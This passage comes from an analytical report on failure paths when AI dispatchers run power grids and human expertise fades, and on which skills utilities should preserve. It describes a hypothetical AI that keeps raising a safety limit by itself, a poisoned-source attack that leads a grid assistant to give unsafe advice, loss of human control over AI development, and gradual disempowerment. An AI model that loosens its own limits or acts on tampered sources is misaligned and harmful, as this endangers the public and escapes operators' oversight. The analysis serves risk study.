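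Each time the AI raised the limit, no harm followed, which seemed to justify the next increase. Anyone could compare the current limit with the original and see a 22 percent rise. Judging whether that rise is dangerous takes expertise, because the AI may have been right that the original limit was too cautious. Someone has to know why engineers chose the original limit and whether the last five summers were hot enough to test the new one.

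Errors can also combine. Say the AI makes 200 changes a month to settings and maintenance plans, 1 percent of them are wrong, and staff find 30 percent of the wrong ones. About 17 errors a year then stay in the system (200 × 12 × 0.01 × 0.7), which makes 84 after five years. Many of these may be harmless alone but dangerous together, such as a limit that is too high on a transformer and a postponed inspection of its cooling fans. The number of possible pairs among *n* errors is:

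*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Seventeen errors can form 136 pairs, and 84 can form 3,486. A fivefold increase in errors therefore produces almost 26 times as many pairs, although most pairs will involve unrelated equipment and do no harm.

If a yearly audit removed half the existing errors, the backlog would stop growing at about 34, where the audit removes as many errors as the AI adds. AI could do much of the auditing. The AI translation of Bun, for example, fixed 128 old bugs. But an audit can't remove errors that the auditor doesn't recognise, and an AI auditor may miss the same errors the dispatcher does.

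### Over-reliance in AI development

The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case describes a similar drift among software engineers. A team starts by giving an AI low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation. The AI does them well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less. It then takes over work that senior engineers used to do. Eventually it writes most new software and may rewrite large parts of the old, or it runs much of the research behind the next AI model. By then the engineers no longer understand the code they are responsible for.

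When the AI changes the code, the company's safety systems may no longer fit it. Suppose engineers write a safety test for a program with three parts, and the AI later reorganises the program into ten. The test can still pass while covering only a fraction of what the program now does. To notice this, somebody has to know both what the test assumes and how the program has changed.

The reviewers call the result "functional loss of control". People control a system only if they know what state it is in and can intervene when it departs from its task. They can lose control even if the model is well aligned, meaning it does what its developers intend. Misalignment would be harder to notice under the same conditions, because people who don't know what the code should look like are unlikely to recognise that something is wrong with it.

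*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls this path "highly plausible" without strong oversight, since organisations drift in this way even in industries with decades of safety experience. The reviewers worked out the path by brainstorming, so this is an informed judgement rather than an observation. Parts of the early stages are visible elsewhere. For example, the developers of Claude Code say that nobody keeps a complete mental model of it. This doesn't show that any company's safety systems have stopped fitting its code, and good tests may make a complete mental model unnecessary.

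### Plausible advice from bad information

An AI can reason well and still give dangerous advice if its information is false or out of date. An example is the hypothetical grid assistant with tampered sources that Thapa and colleagues describe. It draws on engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the network's layout, the vendor's advisories and internal procedures. The failure develops in five steps:

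1. While the grid is under strain, an attacker corrupts one of these sources or an update to the model.
2. The assistant recommends an action that is unsafe but plausible.
3. An operator with too many alerts and too little time accepts the advice because it seems to follow procedure.
4. The action changes protection settings or the assumptions behind dispatch, which puts more stress on neighbouring systems.
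5. Other tools reuse the same false or stale information, which delays containment and complicates the recovery.

A lack of expertise matters most at the third step. An operator who knows only the procedure can confirm that the advice follows it, while one who knows the network may also notice that the advice relies on a line a repair crew took out of service that morning.

The fifth step makes a second opinion less useful. If the assistant, the forecasting tool and the maintenance planner all use the same outdated network diagram, their outputs will probably agree, and an operator may mistake this for three independent confirmations.

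Thapa and colleagues write about security, so their example starts with an attack. A forgotten update could have the same effect, and is probably more common. Their proposed defences include checking where each source came from and whether anyone has altered it, but a genuine diagram could pass both checks and still be two years old. As they point out, such checks don't prove that the AI will behave safely.

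They also want the AI's explanations to help operators decide what to do, by giving the source of the advice, its uncertainty, any limits it would break and the available fallbacks. Such explanations would help a skilled dispatcher a great deal, but a dispatcher who doesn't know that a new substation opened in June may read that the diagram dates from March and see no problem. Thapa and colleagues use the scenario to illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate its probability, so how often any of this would happen is unknown.

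### One model, many operators

When many operators use the same model or supplier, one fault can affect them all. Thapa and colleagues list software libraries, document collections and update channels among the things operators may share without realising it. Two utilities might buy AI dispatchers from different vendors and never learn that both products run on the same model. Tools for listing everything an AI product depends on are still immature, and employees who use public chatbots without permission add dependencies that nobody records.

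Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each have a 5 percent chance of a serious AI fault in a given year, and the region can cope with faults at two of them but not three.

| | Ten independent AIs | One shared AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of utilities with a fault each year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one has a fault | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more have a fault | 1.2% | 5% |
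| Chance that all ten have a fault | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The shared AI gives the region more years without any trouble, but it makes a year that the region can't handle about four times as likely. A single utility would see no difference in its own record. Real utilities would fall somewhere between the two columns, since separate AIs still face the same weather and share training data. Sharing also has benefits, because the vendor learns from every customer's mistakes and can fix a fault for all of them with one correction.

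The failure could begin with an update that makes the AI slightly worse at handling ice storms. All ten utilities install it in spring and notice nothing wrong. In January a storm hits the whole region, and all ten AIs make the same bad choices. Dispatchers who still planned some of the network by hand might have objected to the AI's storm plan in the autumn. Without such dispatchers, the utilities have no independent answer to compare with the AI's, because a neighbouring utility's AI gives the same one. All ten utilities then call the same vendor for a diagnosis on the same night.

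Installing an update at one utility some weeks before the others get it would catch faults that appear in ordinary weather. This would have limited the CrowdStrike crash, because that update went to customers everywhere at once. It would miss the ice-storm fault unless somebody thought to simulate an ice storm.

Thapa and colleagues say evidence on failures that spread between systems through AI is still sparse, partly because they are hard to observe. The CrowdStrike outage showed that a shared supplier can spread a fault through ordinary software, but nobody has good figures for how many utilities depend on the same AI model.

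### A system that nobody can withdraw

The shift leader in the control room suspected a fault, switched the AI off and had to switch it back on. A utility can become this dependent on an AI through a series of reasonable decisions. It first runs the AI alongside its dispatchers, then lets the AI do the routine work, and later stops replacing dispatchers who retire. Meanwhile, it may adapt the network to the AI. If the AI can safely load lines to 95 percent of their limits and people need to stop at 80 percent, the utility can put off building new lines. After some years of growing demand, even expert dispatchers could not supply everyone without the AI.

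Losing the alternative also changes how suspicious people must be before it makes sense to act. If switching off the AI would prevent the harm, it is worth doing when:

probability that the AI is faulty > cost of running without it ÷ harm if the fault continues

Suppose a serious fault in the AI would cause $50 million of harm. With skilled dispatchers, running without the AI during an investigation costs $2 million, so the utility should switch off the AI once a fault seems more than 4 percent likely. Without skilled dispatchers, the utility has to use rolling blackouts that cost $20 million, and the threshold rises to 40 percent. The shift leader who turned the AI back on may therefore have made the right choice. The staff are also less able to judge how likely a fault is, because that takes some of the knowledge they have lost.

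The utility may have less drastic options, such as returning to an earlier version of the AI, letting it make only low-risk decisions, or changing supplier. An earlier version won't help if it has the same fault, and people need to understand the network to know which decisions are low-risk. Changing supplier could take months. The most important decision may have come years earlier, when nobody had reason to suspect the AI and the utility chose not to replace its retiring dispatchers.

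### The gradual disempowerment argument

Competition can push organisations towards this position, because a company that keeps people able to do the AI's work has higher costs than one that doesn't. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and pass on ideas, which limits how badly they can neglect human interests.

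If AI can do these things better or more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Workers have received about 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, but if AI replaces their labour, money will no longer flow mainly to them. Governments funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have similarly little need to listen to its citizens. This could happen even if no AI sought power and each did exactly what its owner asked.

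Several pressures could keep people from stopping the process. Companies and countries that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't. People may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, which makes the takeover more likely. A utility could therefore run short of trainee dispatchers before any AI was good enough to replace them. Losses of human influence in one part of society can also spread to others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers spend the money on lobbying.

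In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say. In the worse outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

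Two related works describe steps between today's AI and that future. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by being more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo in which delegation erodes human ability, as in the accounting firm's skill-loss loop but on a much larger scale, until resistance becomes almost impossible.

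However, dependence doesn't have to end in a permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A utility that can't stop using its AI tonight but could train new dispatchers in four years has not reached that point.

### Objections and replies

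A few people might keep all the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes, argues that if AI is aligned, income will go to the people who own capital, and AI can invest it for them. It adds that the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and that these leaders are few enough to agree on a response. The post's author guesses that a world in which everyone is disempowered despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

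Kulveit replied in the comments that formal power can become empty. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI that serves an institution might likewise leave the person nominally in charge with little to do but sign. Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. Ownership seems likely to protect some people for a long time, so it is easier to believe that power will concentrate than that everyone will lose it, though the difference might not matter much to most citizens.

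Handing decisions to AI could also be good. The same post points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, so it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an aligned AI that makes better ones. A small example is an AI dispatcher that prevents more blackouts than people could. Kulveit asks whose wishes the AI would follow. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a post by one of the paper's authors, adds that a powerful company or government will probably have built the most capable AI, so it won't simply represent each citizen. This is a good reason to care who controls the AI, but it doesn't show that people should keep making decisions they make badly.

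A slow problem also leaves time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and will have powerful AI to help them, so most of the work can wait. This is persuasive for taxes, which a government can change in a year, but less so for skills that take a decade to develop and need experienced teachers. AI tutors might shorten the training, but the utility would still need to start training people before it had an urgent reason to.

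According to *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, people often answer the argument that humans could gradually lose power to AI by pointing to another part of society that will fix the problem. If workers lose their income, they say, the state will redistribute money, and if the state stops listening, culture and democratic institutions will correct it. Each answer is reasonable, but it assumes that the next institution still depends on people. A utility has the same weakness if it plans to borrow dispatchers from a neighbour that relies on the same AI. Institutions under the same pressure won't necessarily all fail, and some may recover while others decline.

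Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises these scenarios more broadly because their feedback always makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, which could slow the adoption of AI, reverse it or send it in a different direction. History gives good reason to expect such conflict. But opposition can restore human control of a service only if people can still run it. A government that ordered every utility to withdraw its AI dispatcher would need trained human dispatchers to take over, or would have to accept blackouts while it trained them.

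## Which failure paths are most plausible, and which could be catastrophic?

The most plausible failures are brief stoppages and missed errors at a single site, and most of them would do limited harm. Among infrastructure failures, very large losses would most plausibly come from a fault in an AI that many operators share, when their staff can't run the service without it. A $100 billion blackout would need several more things to go wrong at once, and no cyberattack on a grid has come close to causing losses that large.

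How likely a path is and how much harm it could do are separate questions, and people can answer them quite differently. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts about 24 risks. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when the experts picked the three risks that most concerned them, but 20th for severity. (Everyone answered the question about concern, while experts rated severity only for risks they knew well.)

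### A severity scale

GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is 700 million person-days without power, or about $143 per person per day. Applying the same rate to smaller losses gives a rough scale:

| Level | Threshold | Blackout of about that size |
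|---|---|---|
| Local | Below the severe level | 250,000 people for a day ($36 million) |
| Severe | Over $1 billion, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties | 7 million people for a day |
| Extreme | Over $10 billion | 10 million people for a week |
| Catastrophic | Over $100 billion or over 1 million deaths | 100 million people for a week |

The severe threshold applies to a single incident and comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold, which they based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government risk scale. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the RAISE Act and California's SB-53 have a lower threshold for human casualties, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The catastrophic threshold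 is the one Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. The extreme level is included because GovAI considers $10 billion attacks "qualitatively easier" and perhaps a more useful trigger for precautions.

The cost per day won't be constant, since a seventh day without power probably does more damage than the first, but the rate gives a sensible answer for the Iberian blackout. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe* (Pastucha, 2025) reports that it affected 60 million people for between six and 24 hours. At that rate, it would have cost between $2.1 billion and $8.6 billion. The investment bank RBC estimated $2.56 billion to $5.11 billion, according to the energy research group EPRINC (2025). But the Spanish government's preliminary upper estimate for Spain was only €800 million, or about $910 million, according to *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m* (Catalan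 News, 2025). The worst European blackout in more than 20 years is therefore above or below the severe threshold depending on the estimate used.

Estimates for larger blackouts vary too. Fortune (2015) describes a study by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge that estimated the cost of a four-day blackout in the northeastern United States at $243 billion, and a worse version at $1 trillion. Anyone using the scale should treat losses of $700 million and $1.5 billion as roughly the same.

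### The paths compared

The table assumes the conditions of the hypothetical control room, where AI makes the routine decisions and few people can replace it.

| Path | How often the trigger occurs | Dependence on missing expertise | How long it can stay hidden | How far it spreads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI stops for minutes or hours | Every year somewhere in a large region | Low on a quiet night, high at the evening peak | Minutes | One operator | Observed with ordinary control software |
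| The AI stops for days or for good | Rare | High | Minutes | One operator, or all users of the model | Observed with ordinary software, inferred for AI |
| Staff miss a harmful order | Unknown, but probably common | High if the error is subtle | Minutes to months | Usually one operator | Observed in medicine and software, inferred for grids |
| Small errors add up | Continuous | High | Years | Usually one operator | Inferred |
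| Bad information produces plausible advice | Unknown | High | Hours to years | Neighbouring systems | Inferred |
| A shared model has a fault | Rare | Moderate for the fault, high for the recovery | Until unusual conditions expose it | Many operators at once | Observed with ordinary software, inferred for AI |
| Nobody can withdraw a suspect AI | Whenever people suspect a fault | Very high | Dependence can build up for years | One operator or a region | Observed on a small scale in accounting |
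| Engineers lose control of AI development | Gradual, with no single trigger | Very high | Years | All users of the resulting models | Early stages observed, the rest inferred |
| People gradually lose influence | Gradual, with no single trigger | Moderate | Decades | Whole societies | Inferred |

Only the brief stop has anything like a measured frequency. The North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026) reports that in 2025, control centres in a grid region stretching from northern Texas into Canada had four serious losses of monitoring or control, which lasted 84 minutes on average. All four happened during or soon after routine maintenance. NERC analysed 521 such failures that utilities across North America had voluntarily reported between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year.

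Those failures disabled the operators' screens or remote controls, not the system that decided what to do. An AI dispatcher might stop more or less often, but if it stopped at the same rate, operators in a region with AI-run utilities would have to take over by hand several times a year, and eventually one of those stops would come at the evening peak.

### What would have to fail together

The control room's unacceptable loss was 100,000 customers without power for a day. Assuming two and a half people per customer, that outage would cost about $36 million. The loss would have to be 28 times larger to count as severe and 2,800 times larger to count as catastrophic.

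To become severe, a local failure has to get past the protection layer, spread to neighbouring networks and last for much of a day. The Iberian blackout did all three, though AI didn't cause it. ENTSO-E calls it "a local issue that escalated very quickly". Automatic systems disconnected customers as planned, but this couldn't stop the collapse because the problem was excessive voltage. Many generators also had protection settings that didn't follow the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs.

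Protection equipment depends on human skill too. In the region that includes North Dakota, 6.3 percent of protection operations in 2025 were faulty, and human errors such as incorrect settings caused about half of the faulty ones that summer. The 6.3 percent includes needless trips, so it isn't the rate at which relays fail to trip. A utility that loses the people who understand relay settings may therefore weaken its protection layer as well as its control room.

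A catastrophic blackout would also have to last about a week across an area with 100 million people. The Iberian blackout happened quickly, but it was 12 to 47 times smaller in person-days, mainly because dispatchers restored most of the power within a day. To keep a grid down for a week, something would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or bring the network down again each time people restarted it. Neighbouring grids would also have to be unable to help the way France and Morocco helped Spain.

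GovAI considers two routes for an attacker, causing physical damage and starting and sustaining a blackout. It finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove. The main difficulty is attacking dozens to hundreds of targets at once, which takes many capabilities and a lot of coordination. GovAI estimates that the necessary disruption is four orders of magnitude greater than that of any recorded grid cyberattack. If the 225,000 customers affected by the 2015 attack in Ukraine represented 560,000 people who lost power for three hours, that attack caused about 70,000 person-days without power, a ten-thousandth of the 700 million needed.

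A shared AI dispatcher could make the coordination easier, because one faulty or tampered update would reach every utility that uses it. This is an inference about future grids, not a GovAI finding. Even then, the fault would have to do lasting damage or defeat repeated restarts. Staff who can run the network by hand can end a pure software fault by switching the AI off, so a lack of expertise probably affects how long a blackout lasts more than whether it starts.

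Anterola and colleagues calculate the chance of a multi-step attack by multiplying the probability of each step, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. The same method works for accidents, and it avoids the mistake of treating safeguards as independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shared AI has a serious fault in 5 percent of years, and one such fault in ten blacks out the region. If skilled dispatchers fail to restore power within a week one time in 100, a week-long blackout happens about once in 20,000 years. If dispatchers who depend on the AI fail one time in five, it happens about once in 1,000 years. The twentyfold difference comes entirely from the dispatchers' failure rate.

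### The case that automation is safer on balance

Automation can reduce total harm even while manual skill declines. Anterola and colleagues use a formula for the expected harm from attacks that adapts easily to failures:

expected harm a year = serious errors a year × share that lead to a loss × harm per loss

Suppose dispatchers working by hand make 20 serious errors a year, and 1 percent of these lead to a blackout costing $50 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Now suppose an AI makes two serious errors a year, but 5 percent lead to a blackout because the staff have lost so much skill. The expected harm falls to $5 million a year, even though each error is five times as likely to cause a blackout. The AI does worse than the dispatchers only if its blackouts cost more than twice as much.

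There are good reasons to expect fewer errors under AI control. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* argues that AI can use large amounts of live data and forecasts to make decisions that keep the grid stable and restore power quickly. Manual control can also fail. When Spain's grid began to collapse, its manually switched voltage equipment had only about 58 percent of its capacity connected. An automatic controller might have connected the rest in time.

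Aviation offers the best long-term record of automation in a dangerous industry. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, reports 2.2 accidents per million departures on scheduled commercial flights in 2025, down from 2.6 in 2024. The rate of fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single accident killed 260 people.

A single year proves little in either direction. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four, but chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in six. The year before, the accident rate rose from 1.87 to 2.56 (ICAO, 2025). The longer trend is more convincing. IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025 (AviationPros, *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*).

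We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from automation, because training, aircraft and oversight also changed. Still, the accident rate fell over the decade, when it should have risen if fading manual skill were making automated flying more dangerous overall. Anyone who argues that a utility should keep dispatching by hand for safety has to explain that decline.

### Does aviation's record carry over?

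The airline record applies only partly to AI-run systems, because airlines automated the flying but kept the pilots. Crews still train for emergencies, even if some of their skills have faded. The record therefore supports automation with trained people in reserve, but it is much weaker evidence about automation after those people have gone. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI in infrastructure to displace workers gradually and leave fewer chances to intervene or reverse course.

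Airlines also have far more experience to learn from, with 38 million flights in 2025 alone. If 100 utilities run the same version of an AI dispatcher for three months before the next major update, they accumulate 25 years of combined operating experience with it. By the 3/*q* rule used for clean audits, showing that this version causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 years of operation would take about 3,000 years without one, or 120 times as much experience. Experience with the previous version is some evidence, but nobody knows how much if the update changed how the AI behaves in a storm.

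A crash is also largely confined to one aircraft, whereas a shared AI could give bad orders to many utilities at once. This raises the harm per loss in the formula above, which could cancel the benefit of fewer errors.

In *Testimony of James B. Robb* (2026), NERC's chief executive told the US Congress that North America faces more frequent and more serious long disruptions, mainly because demand for electricity is growing faster than supply. If so, an AI dispatcher would face more of the unusual crises that Sharma and Pursiainen think AI is least suited to handle.

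On balance, the aviation argument is strong for routine errors at a single utility, where AI will probably reduce total harm even if staff lose skill, but weak for rare failures that hit many utilities at once.

### A ranking

This list ranks the failure paths from most to least plausible over the next ten years, assuming utilities hand dispatch to AI and let manual skill decline. Each entry gives the severity the path could realistically reach.

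1. **A brief stop.** Almost certain somewhere, and usually local. Confidence is high, because ordinary control software already stops several times a year in one region.
2. **A missed harmful order, including one based on bad information.** Likely, usually local, and severe if it sets off a cascade. Confidence is moderate. Skilled people clearly miss automated errors, but nobody has counted the serious errors of an AI dispatcher.
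3. **A long stop, or a suspect AI that nobody can withdraw.** Plausible and possibly severe. Confidence is moderate that it would go badly and low about how often it would happen.
4. **Small errors that add up.** Plausible, and local to severe. Confidence is low, because there is no measured case.
5. **A fault in a shared model.** Less likely in any one year, but severe or extreme when it happens. Confidence is moderate about its reach and low about its probability.
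6. **Loss of control over AI development.** Possible, with early signs already visible, and it could be catastrophic. Confidence is low.
7. **Gradual loss of human influence.** The least tested path, and potentially the most harmful. Confidence is very low, and ten years may be too short to see it.

Ranking these paths by potential severity would almost reverse the order. A utility that wants to avoid its own worst incident should begin with missed errors and long stops. A regulator responsible for a whole region should worry most about a shared fault at utilities that can't run without the AI, because it would spread the most widely and take the longest to recover from.

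The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed were more pessimistic. They gave each of the 24 risks, including overreliance, more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with practical precautions. That looks too high for power grids, given how much would have to fail together. But the survey's scale also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues present the figures as beliefs, not measured frequencies.

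### What would change the ranking

Drill results could raise or lower the ranking of long stops. If crews at several AI-run utilities took over at the evening peak and kept the power on for three days, a long stop would look much less dangerous. Showing this would take a fair number of drills, since ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. The industry already holds large exercises that could include such a test. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC and E-ISAC rehearsed cyber and physical attacks on the North American grid in GridEx VIII in November 2025, and NERC published the lessons in March 2026.

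Incident reports would help most with missed errors. Utilities already report losing their control software, and regulators could ask them to report harmful AI orders too, including those that staff caught in time. The case for automation would be much stronger if AI-run utilities had fewer and shorter blackouts than others over many years and through several bad storms.

If dispatchers at real utilities went from finding 80 percent of planted errors to 30 percent, as in the invented control room, that would justify high confidence in missed errors as a failure path and more spending on it. If detection held steady after five years of working with AI, most of the paths that depend on a lack of expertise would become less plausible.

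To help assess the risk of shared faults, a regulator could require vendors to disclose how many utilities in a region run on the same model. The first fault to hit several utilities at once would be even more informative. Shared faults would look expensive but manageable if most of the utilities switched the AI off and carried on by hand, but they would rank among the most serious failure paths if the utilities had to switch it back on while it was still faulty.

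## Which skills should be preserved?

A utility should preserve the skills that would stop its most likely or most harmful failures, unless it could rebuild or borrow those skills in time or an independent machine could do the job. The hypothetical control room needs people who can restart the network after a total blackout, but it can probably manage without anyone who can work out the cheapest schedule by hand. It doesn't need 30 people who can do everything dispatchers did before the AI arrived.

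### From a failure path to a skill

The threat model already describes each failure as a chain of events. For each event, the analyst asks what a person could do to break the chain, whether there is time to do it, and what they would need to know. In the storm example, a wrong forecast leads the AI to overload a line, and nobody on duty can reconnect the network after the relays trip.

A dispatcher could break this chain early by blocking the AI's order. To do that, the dispatcher would need to know how much current the line can carry in that weather and have enough experience of storms to doubt the forecast. Once the relays start to trip, people may have only seconds to act, so at that point the analyst should look for a better protection layer rather than a skill to preserve. When the network is dark, people have time to act again. They need to know which stations can start without outside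 power and how much demand will return as each district is reconnected.

Each entry on the list should be narrow enough to test. "Dispatching experience" is too vague, while "can see within five minutes that an order will overload a line" is about right. Separating doing a job from judging it also helps. Gan and Gan describe a study that divided 19,265 descriptions of work tasks into producing a first version of something and judging whether it is correct and fit for use. If the AI is running but wrong, the control room needs people who can judge a schedule, but it doesn't need people who can produce one unless the AI is gone.

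People can sometimes keep a skill without keeping the job through which they used to learn it. As Gan and Gan point out, simulations or designed exercises may replace routine work as practice, though someone has to check that this works for each task.

### Difficulty, importance and frequency

Going through every path this way will probably give a longer list than the utility can afford. Nuclear plants have an established way to decide which tasks deserve training. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook* (1994, reaffirmed in 2014), experts list the tasks in a job, and then the people who do the job rate each one from 1 to 5 on three scales.

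| Scale | Rating of 1 | Rating of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Very easy | Extremely difficult |
| Importance | Doing it badly makes no difference to the plant | Doing it badly may cause a serious injury or a site emergency |
| Frequency | Less than once a year | More than once a week |

Training staff average the ratings and run each task through a decision tree, in which difficulty and importance normally count for more than frequency. People can learn a "no train" task on the job. A "train" task needs formal training, such as classes or simulator sessions, and an "overtrain" task also needs periodic practice. A committee then reviews the results. A black start would score 1 for frequency and close to 5 on the other scales, so it belongs on the overtrain list.

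The method needs changes before it will work in an AI-run control room. On the handbook's sample questionnaire, people circle "never" for a task they aren't responsible for and leave its other ratings blank. If the AI does the dispatching, staff could mark manual dispatch "never", and nobody would rate its importance. But people do rate emergency tasks they are responsible for, even ones they have never performed, so the utility can avoid the problem by keeping manual dispatch in the job description.

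The questionnaire also measures how difficult a task is in its typical setting, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to diagnose a fault during an ice storm. By year ten, 24 of the control room's 30 staff can't run the network by hand, so they can only guess how hard it is. Retired dispatchers would give better ratings. The "no train" list needs particular care, because people can't learn a task on the job if the AI always does it.

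These analyses take a lot of work. *Training Task List Reviews*, a bulletin from the American nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), aims to reduce the administrative load. Training guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends detailed analysis for jobs that directly affect nuclear safety, such as control room operator, and much less for jobs in finance or the staff restaurant. A utility could likewise limit the analysis to tasks that appear on its failure paths.

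### Scoring the knowledge that may leave

Another nuclear method starts with the people who hold the knowledge. In the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*, published in 2017, managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

total risk = attrition factor × position factor

The attrition factor is 5 if the employee will probably leave by the end of the next fiscal year, and 1 if they will probably stay until at least the sixth calendar year. The position factor is 5 if the knowledge is critical, unique and undocumented, takes three to five years to acquire, and nobody is ready to take over. It is 1 if the plant can easily hire people who already have the knowledge. If the product of the two factors is 20 or more, the plant should act immediately. If it is 10 to 15, the plant should plan ahead. The IAEA warns that managers tend to give high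 position scores to people who are simply good at their jobs.

The *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024) from Eskom, the South African electricity utility, uses both factors and also covers knowledge held by outside suppliers. A utility with an AI dispatcher should do the same, since the vendor may employ the only people who understand the model.

Suppose the last dispatcher who can do a black start expects to retire in the fourth calendar year from now. The attrition factor of 3 multiplied by the position factor of 5 gives a total of 15, which is below the threshold for immediate action. But if a replacement takes four years to train, the utility has to start now. The IAEA partly addresses this problem by recommending a plan for everyone with a position factor of 5, regardless of when they expect to leave.

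The score also doesn't account for people who stay but lose the skill. A 40-year-old dispatcher who hasn't run the network by hand for eight years has an attrition factor of 1, so their total can't exceed 5, even if they have already lost the skill. A utility could fix this by giving an attrition factor of 5 to anyone who will probably leave or fail an unaided drill within the next year.

The IAEA also recommends comparing the number of people needed for each competence with the number available, counting each person towards only one competence. In the control room, six people can run the network by hand and two can diagnose a fault. If those two are among the six, only five are left to run the network while one diagnoses the fault.

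*When Not to Automate* (2026) proposes a score for deciding whether to automate a role in the first place. Part of it measures how much unwritten knowledge the organisation would lose:

knowledge score = 0.4 × (1 − how fully people can write the knowledge down) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

Adding the terms can rank a noncritical role above a critical one. If each input runs from 0 to 1, a role whose knowledge nobody can write down or recover scores 0.7 even if it isn't critical at all, while a critical role that anybody could relearn from a manual scores only 0.3. Multiplying the terms, as the IAEA does, avoids rewarding a skill just for being rare.

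### A value rule

Ratings can put skills in order, but they don't show how much to spend on them. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review of ways to divide work between people and machines in nuclear plants, found that many methods developed since 1983 are qualitative and descriptive. A rough value in money is:

yearly value of a skill = yearly chance of needing it × days until the utility could rebuild it or bring it in × loss per day

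The utility keeps the skill if this exceeds the yearly cost of preserving it. All the figures below are invented.

| Skill | Calculation | Yearly value | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black start | 0.05 × 10 days × $50 million | $25 million | $2 million | Keep |
| Cost-optimised manual dispatch | 0.2 × 30 days × $0.1 million | $0.6 million | $1 million | Let it lapse |
| Independent checking | 1 undetected error prevented × $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million | Keep |

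The decision to keep black start doesn't depend on precise figures. Suppose the utility's own dispatchers would still need a day to restore power and, judging by drills, would succeed four times out of five. The value falls to $18 million (0.05 × 9 × 50 × 0.8), which is still nine times the cost. With the original figures, black start is worth keeping if the utility expects to need it at least once in 250 years.

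The utility can let cost-optimised dispatch lapse and still keep people who can run the network safely by manual dispatch. They won't find the cheapest mix of power stations, so fuel will cost an extra $100,000 a day while the AI is unavailable. Keeping the cost-optimisation skill would save money only if the utility needed it at least once every three years or so.

Independent checking needs a different calculation because the utility uses it all the time. In the earlier example, staff who keep their detection skill catch one more serious error a year than staff whose skill has faded. If one undetected error in 20 causes a $50 million blackout, avoided blackouts account for $2.5 million of the skill's annual value, and smaller damage avoided could account for the rest. But if a better AI made only 0.57 serious errors a year instead of two, checking would be worth about $0.9 million a year,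 less than it costs. A better AI weakens the case for preserving black start skills much less, because a storm or an attack can still bring the network down.

The number of days is the easiest figure to get wrong. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests tracking "time-to-help", which shows whether useful expertise is still within reach as work becomes more automated. A utility could measure this by asking its neighbours, without warning, how soon they could send a qualified crew. If the answer is one day, keeping its own black-start team is worth $2.5 million a year, barely more than the team costs. But the neighbours may be making the same calculation, and if every utility disbands its team because it expects help from the others, none will have a crew to send.

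The utility should also value some skills together. Black start is worth little if nobody can then run the restored network by hand until the AI returns, so assigning $25 million to each of those skills would count the same benefit twice. Costs overlap too. If people training for black start could learn cost-optimised dispatch for an extra $0.4 million a year instead of $1 million, dispatch would be worth keeping after all.

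### The candidate skills

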